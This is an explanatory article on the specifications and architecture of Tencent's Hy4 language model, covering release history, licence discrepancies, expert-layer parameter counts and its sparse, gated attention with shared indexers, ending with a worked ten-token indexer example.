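# Tencent's Hy4 model: architecture and specifications

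## What Hy4 is and where its specifications are published

Hy4 is a large language model from Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat. It accepts text, images and video and answers in text. It can also operate other software through a command line or a graphical interface. Tencent launched it as an online service on 4 November 2026 and released the model's files for download on 20 November. "Hy" is short for Hunyuan, Tencent's name for its AI models, and Chinese reports usually call the model 腾讯混元Hy4.

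Most reports give only three specifications for Hy4: 770 billion total parameters, 49 billion active parameters per token, and a context window of about one million tokens. An earlier release, Hy4 preview, has the same three specifications, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Hy4 has a vocabulary of 120,832 tokens. It turns each incoming token into a vector, a list of 6,144 numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Every layer does much the same kind of calculation but uses its own parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token to output, adds it to the input, and runs the calculation again.

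Attention is the step in a layer that lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. The model scores each earlier token for relevance and mixes in the most from those that score highest. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In most of Hy4's layers, this network consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This design is called a mixture of experts, and it is why Hy4 has one parameter count for the whole model and a much smaller one for the parameters used on each token.

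The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The user's question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the model's own output must all fit inside it. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, by the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but has not been trained as an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and use tools, which produces an instruct model. Post-training changes the values of the parameters but normally not their number, so a base model and its instruct model usually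 have the same specifications.

Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, often at length. The extra tokens take time and use up part of the context window. In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes two settings for reasoning effort, "high" and "no_think", which he found in the preview's chat template, the file that converts a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model expects. The default is "high", the slower of the two.

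A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Other people can then run the model on their own machines, train it further and examine its files. Tencent and much of the press call Hy4 "open-source", but many programmers reserve that term for releases that include everything needed to rebuild the software. For a language model, that would include the training data. Press reports on the Hy4 release mention weights, deployment instructions and fine-tuning resources, but no training data.

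### The releases and their dates

Tencent rebuilt its training infrastructure in February 2026 and has since brought out a major version every two months on average, according to IT168's *腾讯混元 Hy4 preview发布，稳居开源模型第一梯队* (2026). The company publishes a preview, collects reactions from users and follows with a final version. The sequence so far:

- 23 April 2026: Hy3 preview. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 24)* (2026) gives it 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and a context of up to 256,000 tokens.
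- 6 July: Hy3, by the date in Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026). Willison lists the same three figures for it as Caixin did for its preview.
- 28 August: Hy4 preview, which accepts text only. Tencent released the weights on the same day.
- 4 November: Hy4, through Tencent's own products and paid online access for developers.
- 16 November: Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper model that reads text and images. Its weights followed on 18 November.
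- 20 November: the weights of Hy4.

Sources differ by a day on the date of Hy4 flash because Tencent (2026) dated its English press release 17 November. *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix or ifeng), gives the model's size as about 220 billion parameters, while Telecompaper's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash AI model with lower inference costs* gives 224 billion. The smaller figure looks like a rounding of the larger. Both reports give 12 billion active parameters and include about 64 billion in the total for a component called Engram.

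Between Hy3 and Hy4 preview, the total parameter count grew about 2.6 times, the active parameter count 2.3 times and the context window four times. A specification with 295 billion parameters therefore belongs to the Hy3 generation, and one with 220 or 224 billion belongs to Hy4 flash. Hy4 is harder to tell from its preview because their headline numbers match and writers often shorten "Hy4 preview" to "Hy4". In August, for example, Willison introduced the preview's template as "Hy4's". The page title of Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) includes "AI model with 770 billion parameters", but in the article the journalist gives that figure for the preview.

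The quickest way to tell which release a page describes is to check its date. Anything from before 4 November describes the preview, whatever name it uses. On later or undated pages, image or video input, a vision transformer (the network that turns images into vectors) or a module called DFly2 indicates the November models. So does a base model, because Tencent published no base version of the preview. On download sites, readers can identify the model by its full repository name, since "Hy4-preview", "Hy4-flash" and "Hy4-base" are separate repositories with separate files.

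### Files and documents

Tencent released Hy4 in three versions, as 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reported that day. The standard version is the instruct model, which most people will want. The FP8 version is the instruct model in a number format that uses one byte per parameter, half as much as the common BF16 format. The base model is for people who want to do their own post-training. All three are on GitHub, Hugging Face, ModelScope and GitCode, which host code and models.

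File size gives a rough independent check on a parameter count. Willison recorded a download of 1.56 terabytes for the preview. Tencent advertised 770 billion parameters for it, which would take 1.54 terabytes at two bytes each, so the two figures agree to within about one per cent.

The documents about Hy4 differ considerably in what they disclose. The launch announcement is a press release about the model's abilities and contains little about its architecture. In it, Tencent described image understanding and computer use, reported a blind test with 213 finance professionals, and promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". They came sixteen days later.

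The model card, the description that accompanies a model's files on Hugging Face, describes most of the architecture. Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, the card for the preview, gives the total and active parameter counts and the number of layers, and has sections on benchmarks, known limitations, deployment and licence. The card for Hy4-base is organised similarly. Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026), an entry on a Japanese site that tracks open-weight models, reproduces its specification list and Tencent's own benchmark comparison of Hy4's base model with those of its competitor DeepSeek.

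TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, based its short report *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) on Tencent's GitHub page. According to TechNode, the page contains the headline figures, fine-tuning resources, and deployment instructions for vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models on servers. The system card, which Tencent published with the weights, covers safety testing and known risks.

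Model repositories normally also contain a configuration file, which few press reports mention. It lists settings, such as the number of layers and the length of the vectors, that the software uses to build an empty network before loading the weights. The file is better evidence of a model's specifications than any press release, because a wrong layer size will usually make loading fail. The context length is an exception, because the developer sets this limit and the model will still load if it is higher than the model can properly use.

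### When Tencent confirmed the parameter count

Tencent (2026) gave the total and active parameter counts and the context length in the first sentence of its August announcement of the Hy4 preview. Its press release for the November launch focused on the model's abilities, and Radar Digital pointed out the next day that Tencent had not confirmed in the release whether all of the preview's specifications still applied.

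On launch day, 4 November, TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) nevertheless gave the total as 770 billion parameters and linked to a research page on Tencent's site. The number may have come from that page or, equally, from the preview. The article gave neither an active parameter count nor a context length. When TechNode covered the release of the weights on 20 November, it gave all three figures and cited Tencent's GitHub page. A figure of "49 billion active" for Hy4 in an article from early November probably comes from the preview.

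### The licence

Sources disagree about which licence Tencent released Hy4 under. TechNode reported Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification. Local Model Watch lists "tencent-hy-license" for Hy4-base, which its software collected from Tencent's official Hugging Face account. The site's editors evidently take licence terms seriously, since it has a heading for tests not run for licence reasons. 凤凰网 did not name a licence in its report on the release.

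Tencent's other releases do not settle the question, because the company has used more than one licence:

- For Hy3 preview, Tencent entered the licence as "other", the label on Hugging Face for terms outside the site's standard list.
- The weights of Hy4 preview are under Apache 2.0, according to Radar Digital.
- Hy4 flash is under the Tencent Hy License, as TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) and 凤凰网 both reported. 凤凰网 adds that the licence lets developers deploy the model, fine-tune it and build applications on it.

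Both accounts of Hy4's licence could be true. Tencent may have licensed the base and instruct models differently, or Apache 2.0 may cover the code on GitHub while the weights have their own terms. The preview's licence may also have been carried over to the final version by mistake, though this is somewhat less likely because TechNode had reported Hy4 flash's different licence only a day earlier. Local Model Watch dates the Hy4-base repository to 18 November, two days before the public release, so Tencent could also have changed the licence label in between.

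The conflict over the licence is unresolved. For the base model, the Hugging Face label is the stronger evidence because it belongs to the repository that holds the weights. For the instruct and FP8 versions, TechNode is the only source on the licence. A company that plans to build on Hy4 should read the licence file in the exact repository it downloads from, and keep a copy, before relying on Apache 2.0.

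### Main specifications

All the technical figures in the table come from Tencent. "Card" means Tencent's model card for Hy4-base, as Local Model Watch reproduces it, and "GitHub" means Tencent's GitHub page, as TechNode reports it. The 770 billion figure covers only the backbone, which is the main stack of layers without the parts that handle images or speed up generation. A dense layer has no experts, so every token uses its whole feed-forward network.

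| Specification | Hy4 | From Tencent's own pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images, video | Yes: GitHub |
| Design | Mixture of experts | Yes: card, GitHub |
| Total parameters, backbone | 770 billion | Yes: card, GitHub |
| Active parameters per token, backbone | 49 billion | Yes: card, GitHub |
| Vision transformer | 1.23 billion parameters | Yes: card |
| DFly2 module | 3.3 billion parameters | Yes: card |
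| Layers in the backbone | 78 (1 dense, 77 with experts) | Yes: card |
| Vector length (hidden size) | 6,144 | Yes: card |
| Vocabulary | 120,832 tokens | Yes: card |
| Attention | Gated DeepSeek Sparse Attention with IndexCache, a design that reads only selected earlier tokens | Yes: card |
| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens | Yes: card; "about one million" from GitHub |
| Versions for download | Instruct, FP8, base | Press report by 凤凰网; the card confirms the base version |
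| Licence | Apache 2.0 or Tencent Hy License | Conflicting: Apache 2.0 from GitHub, Tencent Hy License from the Hugging Face label of Hy4-base |

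## Experts and parameter counts

Readers can calculate Hy4's two headline parameter counts from a few published dimensions. The most complete list of those dimensions is on Tencent's model card for Hy4 preview. Local Model Watch reproduces the list for the final version, which has the same number of layers, vector length and totals but omits the number of experts. The expert figures below therefore come from the preview. They very probably apply to Hy4 too, but the matching totals don't prove it, because 512 experts of half the size, with twice as many in use, would give almost the same counts.

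### One token's path through an expert layer

The first of the 78 layers has an ordinary feed-forward network. Each of the other 77 has 256 routed experts, which process only some tokens, and one shared expert, which processes all of them. Each also has its own router, a small matrix that selects the experts. Once attention has updated a token's vector, the rest happens in four steps:

1. The router multiplies the vector by a matrix of 6,144 × 256 parameters. This gives one number per routed expert, and a sigmoid function turns each number into a score between 0 and 1.
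2. The router adds a stored correction, or bias, to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest results.
3. The eight chosen experts and the shared expert each process the same vector, and each produces a new vector of 6,144 numbers.
4. The layer multiplies each routed expert's output by a weight based on its score, adds up the eight results, multiplies the sum by 2.827 and adds the shared expert's output.

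As a formula, with x for the incoming vector, S for the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ for the chosen experts and g₁ to g₈ for their weights:

output = S(x) + 2.827 × (g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x))

Most of this is visible in vLLM's source code for the model. The sigmoid scoring and the factor of 2.827 also appear in SGLang's guide to running Tencent's preview. vLLM's code has a setting that divides the eight scores by their sum, so the weights add up to 1. The setting is on by default for Hy3, according to vLLM's configuration page *hy v3*, and is probably on for Hy4 preview too. If it is, and the eight scores add up to 4, an expert with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.2. After multiplication by 2.827, its output counts 0.57 times as much as the shared expert's.

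DeepSeek's models have a similar multiplier. The Chinese article *DeepSeek-V4-Flash 架构深度拆解* gives a value of 1.5 for one of them and describes the same order of operations, with the shared expert added last. Tencent may have chosen its value because it is very close to the square root of eight, 2.828. The average of eight unrelated vectors of equal length is shorter than any one of them by about that factor, so the multiplication would restore the routed experts' combined output to the size of a single expert's.

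Each expert has three matrices. The "gate" and "up" matrices each turn the 6,144 numbers into 2,048. The expert passes the gate result through SiLU, a smooth function that shrinks negative values towards zero, then multiplies the output by the up result position by position. The "down" matrix turns the product back into 6,144 numbers. The routed experts, but not the shared expert, cap gate values at 10 and keep up values between −10 and 10, presumably to stop rare extreme values from disturbing the calculation.

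The router chooses eight experts for every token in every layer, so a single token passes through 77 different sets of eight. Each expert is a block of parameters that the router was trained to select for some vectors and not for others. Tencent's model card does not assign the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, though the name may suggest them.

### Load balancing

Without balancing, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts then get more training, improve faster and receive still more tokens, while others learn very little. Uneven use also slows inference. *Hy4-preview (Experimental)*, vLLM-Ascend's guide for Huawei's Ascend chips, describes a setup that splits each layer's routed experts across 16 chips, with 16 experts on each. If many tokens need experts on the same chip, the other 15 chips have to wait for it.

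Tencent's card does not discuss load balancing, but Hy4 probably uses DeepSeek's "auxiliary-loss-free" method. vLLM's loading code looks in the model's files for a set of values named "e_score_correction_bias", one per expert, which are the corrections in step 2. DeepSeek uses the same name for the values in its method, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *DeepSeek-V4*. During training, the developer lowers an expert's bias when it receives too many tokens and raises it when it receives too few. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, because the weights in step 4 come from the original scores. Older methods instead add a penalty for uneven use, called an auxiliary loss, to the training loss, and this penalty can conflict with learning to predict the next token.

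The documentation for Hy3 calls its equivalent setting a "load-balancing bias", so Hy4 preview almost certainly uses DeepSeek's method or something close to it. The files cannot show how quickly Tencent adjusted the biases, whether it also used a penalty, or how evenly the finished model spreads tokens across its experts.

vLLM's code settles one further detail. DeepSeek-V3 sorted its experts into groups and allowed each token to use only some of the groups. The code for Hy4 preview puts all 256 experts in a single group, so any eight can work together. It can also keep extra copies of busy experts to even out the load. The copies take up memory, but they do not add to the model's parameter count.

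### Rebuilding the two totals

Each expert's three matrices have a total of 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37,748,736 parameters. The model has 257 experts in each of 77 layers, so its 19,789 experts have 747.0 billion parameters in total. About 23 billion of the model's 770 billion parameters are outside the experts.

The configuration values in SGLang's guide account for nearly all of the remainder. Most of it is in the attention matrices, which have 265.7 million parameters per layer:

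- 46.1 million for the queries, the vectors that represent what a token is looking for: 6,144 × 2,048 plus 2,048 × 16,384. The 16,384 comes from 64 attention heads with 256 numbers each.
- 18.2 million for the keys and values, which represent what earlier tokens have to offer: 6,144 × 576 plus 512 × 28,672.
- 100.7 million for the output: 16,384 × 6,144.
- 100.7 million for the gate, which adjusts the strength of each number in the attention result: 6,144 × 16,384.

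The full count is below. The embeddings are two large tables. One turns each input token into a vector, and the other turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The indexers select which earlier tokens attention uses, and the iHC matrices control how information passes between layers.

| Part | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
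| Routed experts | 77 × 256 × 37.75 million (8 of 256 active) | 744.1 | 23.3 |
| Shared experts | 77 × 37.75 million | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 78 × 265.7 million | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Embeddings | 2 × 120,832 × 6,144 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dense feed-forward network | 3 × 6,144 × 18,432 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Indexers | 21 × 9.4 million | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Routers | 77 × 6,144 × 256 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| iHC | 156 × 24,576 × 8 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
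| **Sum** | | **769.9** | **49.1** |

Both sums round to Tencent's figures, but two rows depend on assumptions about the design. The guide states only that the gate works on each element separately, and the matrix size above is the natural reading of that. Without this matrix, the total would be about 762 billion and the active count about 41 billion, so Tencent's totals support this reading. The indexer row assumes DeepSeek's standard layout. AngelSlim's *Hy4 preview GGUF*, a page of compressed versions made with Tencent's compression toolkit, reports 105 indexer tensors totaling 0.21 gibibytes, which fits 21 indexers of this size with five tensors each.

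The preview's file size provides another check on its total parameter count, without using the published dimensions. qtum's *Hy4 preview GGUF*, another set of compressed versions, lists the uncompressed model as 1,435.7 gibibytes at an average of 16.02 bits per parameter, which gives 769.8 billion parameters. Tencent is still the only source for the final version's total.

Almost half of the active parameters are outside the experts. Attention accounts for 20.7 billion of the 49 billion active parameters but less than 3% of the total, because every token uses all of the attention matrices and only a small fraction of the experts. The 49 billion also appears to include the whole input embedding table, although each token uses only one row of it. Without that table, the active count would be about 48.3 billion.

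### What the headline counts leave out

TechNode attributes the 770 billion to Hy4's "language backbone", and the qualification matters. Tencent's list for the final version excludes three parts:

- the vision transformer, with 1.23 billion parameters
- the adapter, which connects the vision transformer to the language model and has no published size
- DFly2, apparently a module for faster generation, with 3.3 billion parameters

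Based on the two known figures, the complete model has at least 774.5 billion parameters. Tencent gives the active count as 49 billion for text plus 1.23 billion for vision. The vision transformer runs only on images and video, so the sum of 50.23 billion per token overstates the active count for most uses.

The preview's total left out a larger part, its multi-token-prediction (MTP) layer, which also speeds up generation. vLLM's *Hy4-preview Usage Guide* counts this layer separately, as Tencent does, and lists 10 billion parameters for it, of which 0.7 billion are active. That is about the size of one more expert layer, which has 9.7 billion parameters in its 257 experts and another 0.27 billion in its attention matrices. Including the MTP layer, the preview has about 780 billion parameters.

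This explains two small discrepancies. The MTP layer takes up about 20 gigabytes, which is the gap between the preview's download size and the size expected for 770 billion parameters. Qtum's page lists "780B total parameters", but the file measured there holds 770 billion. If it held 780 billion, it would have less than two bytes per parameter, too few for BF16.

Several other slips are easy to make when working with these numbers:

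- Dividing 770 billion by 256 gives about 3 billion parameters per expert, and eight of those make 24 billion. The first figure is wrong by a factor of 80, because each layer has its own 256 experts. The second looks plausible only by coincidence.
- Counting eight active experts per layer and forgetting the shared one loses 2.9 billion active parameters.
- Counting experts in all 78 layers adds 9.7 billion to the total. Hy4's first layer has none.
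- Assuming two matrices per expert, as in older feed-forward networks, gives only 498 billion parameters for all the experts.

According to qtum, the routed experts make up 96.5% of the weights, close to the 96.6% in the count above. AngelSlim's figure of 97.7% is too high, because it would mean about 752 billion parameters, more than the routed and shared experts have together.

### What each count predicts

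The memory Hy4 needs depends on its total parameter count. Each token uses only 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, but the next token may need a different eight, and the router doesn't select them until it processes that token. If the router chose experts uniformly at random, 100 tokens would use about 96% of a layer's experts. Real choices are less random, so reaching that share takes more tokens, but running Hy4 at full speed still requires keeping all 770 billion parameters in memory.

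For each token, every active parameter in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition, so 49 billion active parameters require roughly 98 billion operations. A dense model with 770 billion parameters would need about 1.5 trillion, nearly 16 times as many. These estimates exclude the operations that compare a token with earlier ones, which increase with the length of the text.

The time and cost of an answer depend on how many tokens the model generates, which neither parameter count measures. With the same number of active parameters, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers does ten times the computation of one that writes 1,000. Tencent lists overlong reasoning among the preview's known problems.

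### Comparison with other models

The same arithmetic also works for Hy3. Tencent's card for Hy3 preview lists 80 layers, a vector length of 4,096 and 192 experts per layer, eight of them active. SGLang's page on Hy3 adds a shared expert, and vLLM's page lists an expert width of 1,536. If one layer is dense, as in Hy4, the model has 295.0 billion parameters, 20.7 billion of them active, compared with Tencent's figures of 295 billion and 21 billion. These totals again exclude the MTP layer, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

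Hy4 has 28 billion more active parameters than Hy3, and over half of that increase is outside the experts. Its attention matrices have 266 million parameters per layer, compared with about 75 million in Hy3.

DeepSeek's V4 models, from April 2026, are the closest comparison outside Tencent. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters for V4-Pro and 284 billion for V4-Flash. *DeepSeek‑V4 Local Deployment*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, lists 49 billion active parameters for V4-Pro and 13 billion for V4-Flash. The last column of the table shows the base models' scores, as measured by Tencent, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The Hy3 score is for the preview version.

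| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share | Routed experts per layer | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 770 | 49 | 6.4% | 256, with 8 active (preview) | 57.2 |
| Hy4 flash | 220–224 | 12 | about 5.4% | – | 37.5 |
| Hy3 | 295 | 21 | 7.1% | 192, with 8 active | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | 384, with 6 active | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 4.6% | 256, with 6 active | 31.3 |

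V4-Pro needs about as much computation per token as Hy4 but has twice as many parameters. *DeepSeek V4*, an online summary of the design, lists V4-Pro's configuration in a table. V4-Pro has more parameters because it has more experts per layer than Hy4 and each is larger, with 66 million parameters. Its computation per token is similar because a token uses only six of those experts plus the shared one, and passes through 61 layers instead of Hy4's 78.

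Some developers put both the total and active parameter counts in a model's name. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. By the same convention, Hy4 would be named Hy4-770B-A49B.

Model size and ability are only loosely connected, as the SimpleQA scores show. The two largest models score highest, which makes sense because models store facts in their parameters. But Hy4 scores five points higher than V4-Pro with less than half the parameters, and Hy4 flash beats Hy3 preview by eleven points although both its parameter counts are lower. The models also differ in training data and methods, which neither count reflects.

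Size matters even less on other tests. On MBPP-plus, a set of short Python programming problems, Hy4's base model scores 74.0, behind the base models of Hy3 preview at 77.4 and V4-Flash at 76.8. Small gaps on this test deserve some caution, since Tencent's card from April listed Hy3 preview at 78.7. Still, if parameter count measured programming ability, a model with 2.6 times the parameters should win easily. Post-training can also change the ranking of these base models.

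## How attention chooses which tokens to read

Attention holds less than 3% of Hy4's parameters, but it largely determines the computing resources a million-token context needs. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the tokens before it. In Hy4, a small scoring network called the indexer first picks at most 2,048 of those earlier tokens, and attention reads only those. Tencent calls this design Gated DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or Gated DSA.

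Like the expert figures, the dimensions in this section come from Tencent's card for the preview and very probably still apply.

### Ordinary attention and its cost

Each token's vector gives rise to a query, a key and a value. To process token t, attention takes its query q and compares it with the key k of every token s up to and including t itself:

score(t, s) = (qₜ · kₛ) / √d

The dot means multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and attention uses the weights to mix the values v:

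weight(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / Σᵣ exp(score(t, r)), with r running from 1 to t

output(t) = Σₛ weight(t, s) × vₛ

Each layer of Hy4 does this in parallel in 64 attention heads. Each head has its own queries, so different heads can pick out different information.

The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so a text of L tokens needs L(L + 1)/2 comparisons. That is 500,500 for 1,000 tokens and about two million for 2,000, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. At Hy4's limit of 1,048,576 tokens, each head in each layer would need about 550 billion comparisons.

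### Compressing the keys, values and queries

Hy4 first reduces the memory needed for each comparison. A matrix reduces a token's vector from 6,144 numbers to 512, and another 64 numbers encode the token's position. All 64 heads share these 576 numbers. DeepSeek calls the method multi-head latent attention (MLA), and vLLM's code uses the same name for Hy4's attention.

Without compression, each head would need a key and a value of 256 numbers each, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, 57 times more than Hy4 stores. Tencent's previous generation, Hy3, instead saved memory by having several heads share a key and a value. Its settings in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.hy_v3.config* list eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers per token in every layer.

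The model could expand the 512 numbers back into separate keys and values, but it doesn't have to. Multiplying a query by the expansion matrix once gives the same scores as expanding every stored key. The formula in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which covers DeepSeek's version, shows the result. With c for the 512 compressed numbers and p for the 64 position numbers, a head's score is:

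score(t, s) = λ × (q_content · cₛ + q_position · pₛ)

Here λ is a fixed scaling factor. The head then mixes the compressed entries directly, so c serves as both key and value. Another matrix converts the mixture into the head's 256 output numbers.

The model also compresses queries to 2,048 numbers, then expands them to 16,384. This saves parameters, because a single direct matrix in each layer would add 4.3 billion to the model's total. It doesn't save storage, because the model uses each query once and discards it.

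### The indexer

Compression leaves the number of comparisons unchanged. DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces it with the indexer, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, defines by one formula:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · kₛ)

I(t, s) estimates how useful token s is to token t. In Hy4, the sum runs over the indexer's own 32 heads. Each head has a 128-number query and a weight w, both computed from the current token. All 32 heads share one 128-number key per earlier token. ReLU, which DeepSeek chose because it runs fast, replaces negative results with zero.

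The model ranks all the tokens by this score and keeps the top 2,048. Attention then runs as before, but only over those tokens. All 64 heads use the same list, according to a comment in vLLM's code for Hy4. The selection has no effect on the first 2,048 tokens of a text, because they all fit within the limit.

Scoring a token this way takes 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications. Reading it with full attention takes 64 × (576 + 512) = 69,632, or 17 times as many.

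An indexer needs its own training signal. Picking the top 2,048 is an all-or-nothing step, so the error in the model's next-token prediction cannot flow back through it to show which scores should have been higher. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to imitate full attention, in two stages:

1. In the warm-up stage, attention still read every token, and DeepSeek froze all the parameters except the indexer's. For each token, it added up the attention weights of all the heads and rescaled them to total 1. It then trained the indexer to match that distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
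2. In the sparse stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. The indexer continued to imitate attention, now only over the selected tokens, while the rest of the model learned from next-token prediction.

DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, so the model's performance can be compared before and after the change. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher than its predecessor in reasoning mode, and DeepSeek found no substantial loss on other tests with long or short inputs. Tencent does not explain in its model card how it trained Hy4's indexers or when in pre-training it switched to sparse attention.

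### The gate and the sinks

The "gated" part of the name refers to a step after attention has mixed the values. Tencent's card names the gate without defining it. The usual form comes from work by Qiu and colleagues in 2025, which *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) summarizes:

gated output = output × σ(xW)

Here x is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the same sigmoid as in the router, so every gate value is between 0 and 1. Each gate value multiplies the attention result at its own position, so a value near 0 mostly removes that part of the result and a value near 1 leaves it nearly unchanged.

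Gates help because softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. In many models, most of that weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, gating reduced the share of attention on the first token from 47% to under 5%. The average gate value was about 0.12, so the gates blocked most of the attention output. The models could also be trained at higher learning rates without becoming unstable.

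*Gated Sparse Attention* lists two effective positions for a gate, on attention's output and on the values. Several pieces of evidence place Hy4's on the output, before the final output matrix:

- qtum, whose compressed version of the preview required going through its files, describes a "gated output path".
- A gate at that point needs a matrix of the size that fits Tencent's parameter totals. If the gate came after the output matrix, it would need only 6,144 × 6,144, and the model would have about 44 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion.
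- A gate on the values would require 16,384 extra numbers for each earlier token, which would undo the compression.

The sigmoid is an inference from the published work. Readers who need the exact function can check HYV4MLAAttention, the class that handles attention in vLLM's code.

Hy4 has a second remedy for the same problem, which Tencent's specification table omits. Each head has one learned number called a sink, for a total of 64 per layer. The software adds exp(sink) to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. According to vLLM's developers, its general code for sparse attention would have ignored the sinks without an error message, so they wrote a version for Hy4. Other software that ignores the sinks would produce slightly wrong results, also without an error message.

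### IndexCache

The indexer still has to score every earlier token. With one indexer in each layer, that work becomes the bottleneck in long texts. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, found that most of this work is redundant. Adjacent layers had 70–100% of their selected tokens in common.

The method divides the layers into "full" layers, which run their own indexers to select tokens, and "shared" layers, which have no indexer and use the list from the nearest full layer before them. The first layer must be full, since it has no earlier list to copy. Shared layers still compute their own queries and attention weights, so two layers with the same list can take quite different information from the listed tokens.

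In Hy4 preview, 21 of the 78 layers are full and 57 are shared, according to qtum. vLLM's code is consistent with this. It allocates one buffer for 2,048 positions per token, passes it to every layer, and skips indexer weights for shared layers.

Tencent's model card does not list which 21 layers have full indexers. Putting one in every fourth layer, starting with the first, would give 20. Putting them in the first three layers and then every fourth (7, 11 and so on to 75) would give 21, but so would many other patterns. Bai and colleagues' tests on a 30-billion-parameter model show that the choice of layers matters a great deal unless the developer trains the model for it. Their scores are averages over five long-context tests. The retrained model has its own baseline because it went through a separate, shorter training run.

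| Indexers kept | Evenly spaced, no retraining | Best layers by search, no retraining | Evenly spaced, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| Half | 47.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| A quarter | 43.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| An eighth | 35.3 | 46.1 | – |

The search starts with an indexer in every layer. At each step, it tests removing each remaining indexer and drops the one whose absence harms next-token prediction least. Retraining instead trains each remaining indexer to match the average attention of all the layers it serves, while the shared layers adapt to token lists chosen in other layers. After that, spacing the indexers evenly works well enough. Tencent could have used either method, though a company already training a new model has little reason not to train it for sharing.

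With a quarter of the indexers, the 30-billion-parameter model read a 200,000-token prompt in 10.7 seconds instead of 19.5, then generated 86 tokens per second instead of 58. At 10,000 tokens, reading was only 1.27 times as fast, because indexing is a smaller part of the work in short texts. Hy4 probably gains less at the same length, because it has 49 billion active parameters to the small model's 3 billion, and other calculations take up more of its time. GLM-5, with 40 billion active parameters, is a better guide, and Bai and colleagues measured a speed-up of at least 1.3 times beyond 100,000 tokens. GLM-5's average long-context score fell from 78.4 to 78.0 when a search chose which layers kept their indexers, and to 72.7 when those layers were evenly spaced.

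A later paper, *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), tested the method on DeepSeek-V3.2 and also found little harm from keeping a quarter of the indexers. Without retraining, scores fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points on three long-context benchmarks, within the margin of error. However, keeping half the indexers caused a significant loss on one benchmark where keeping a quarter did not. Keeping only one indexer in 32 lowered the LongBench v2 score by almost 30 points. Hy4 keeps 27%, which is above the level where serious losses begin in both papers.

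### A ten-token example

Suppose a model has read "The red key opens the shed. The blue key", which is ten tokens counting the full stop, and can keep only three. It is processing the tenth token, "key", to predict what comes next. Its indexer has two heads, with weights of 1.0 and 0.5. All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Head 1: q · k | Head 2: q · k | Index score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
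| 1 The | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| 2 red | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | |
| 3 key | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | yes |
| 4 opens | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | yes |
| 5 the | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| 6 shed | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | |
| 7 . | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | |
| 8 The | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| 9 blue | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | yes |
| 10 key | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 | |

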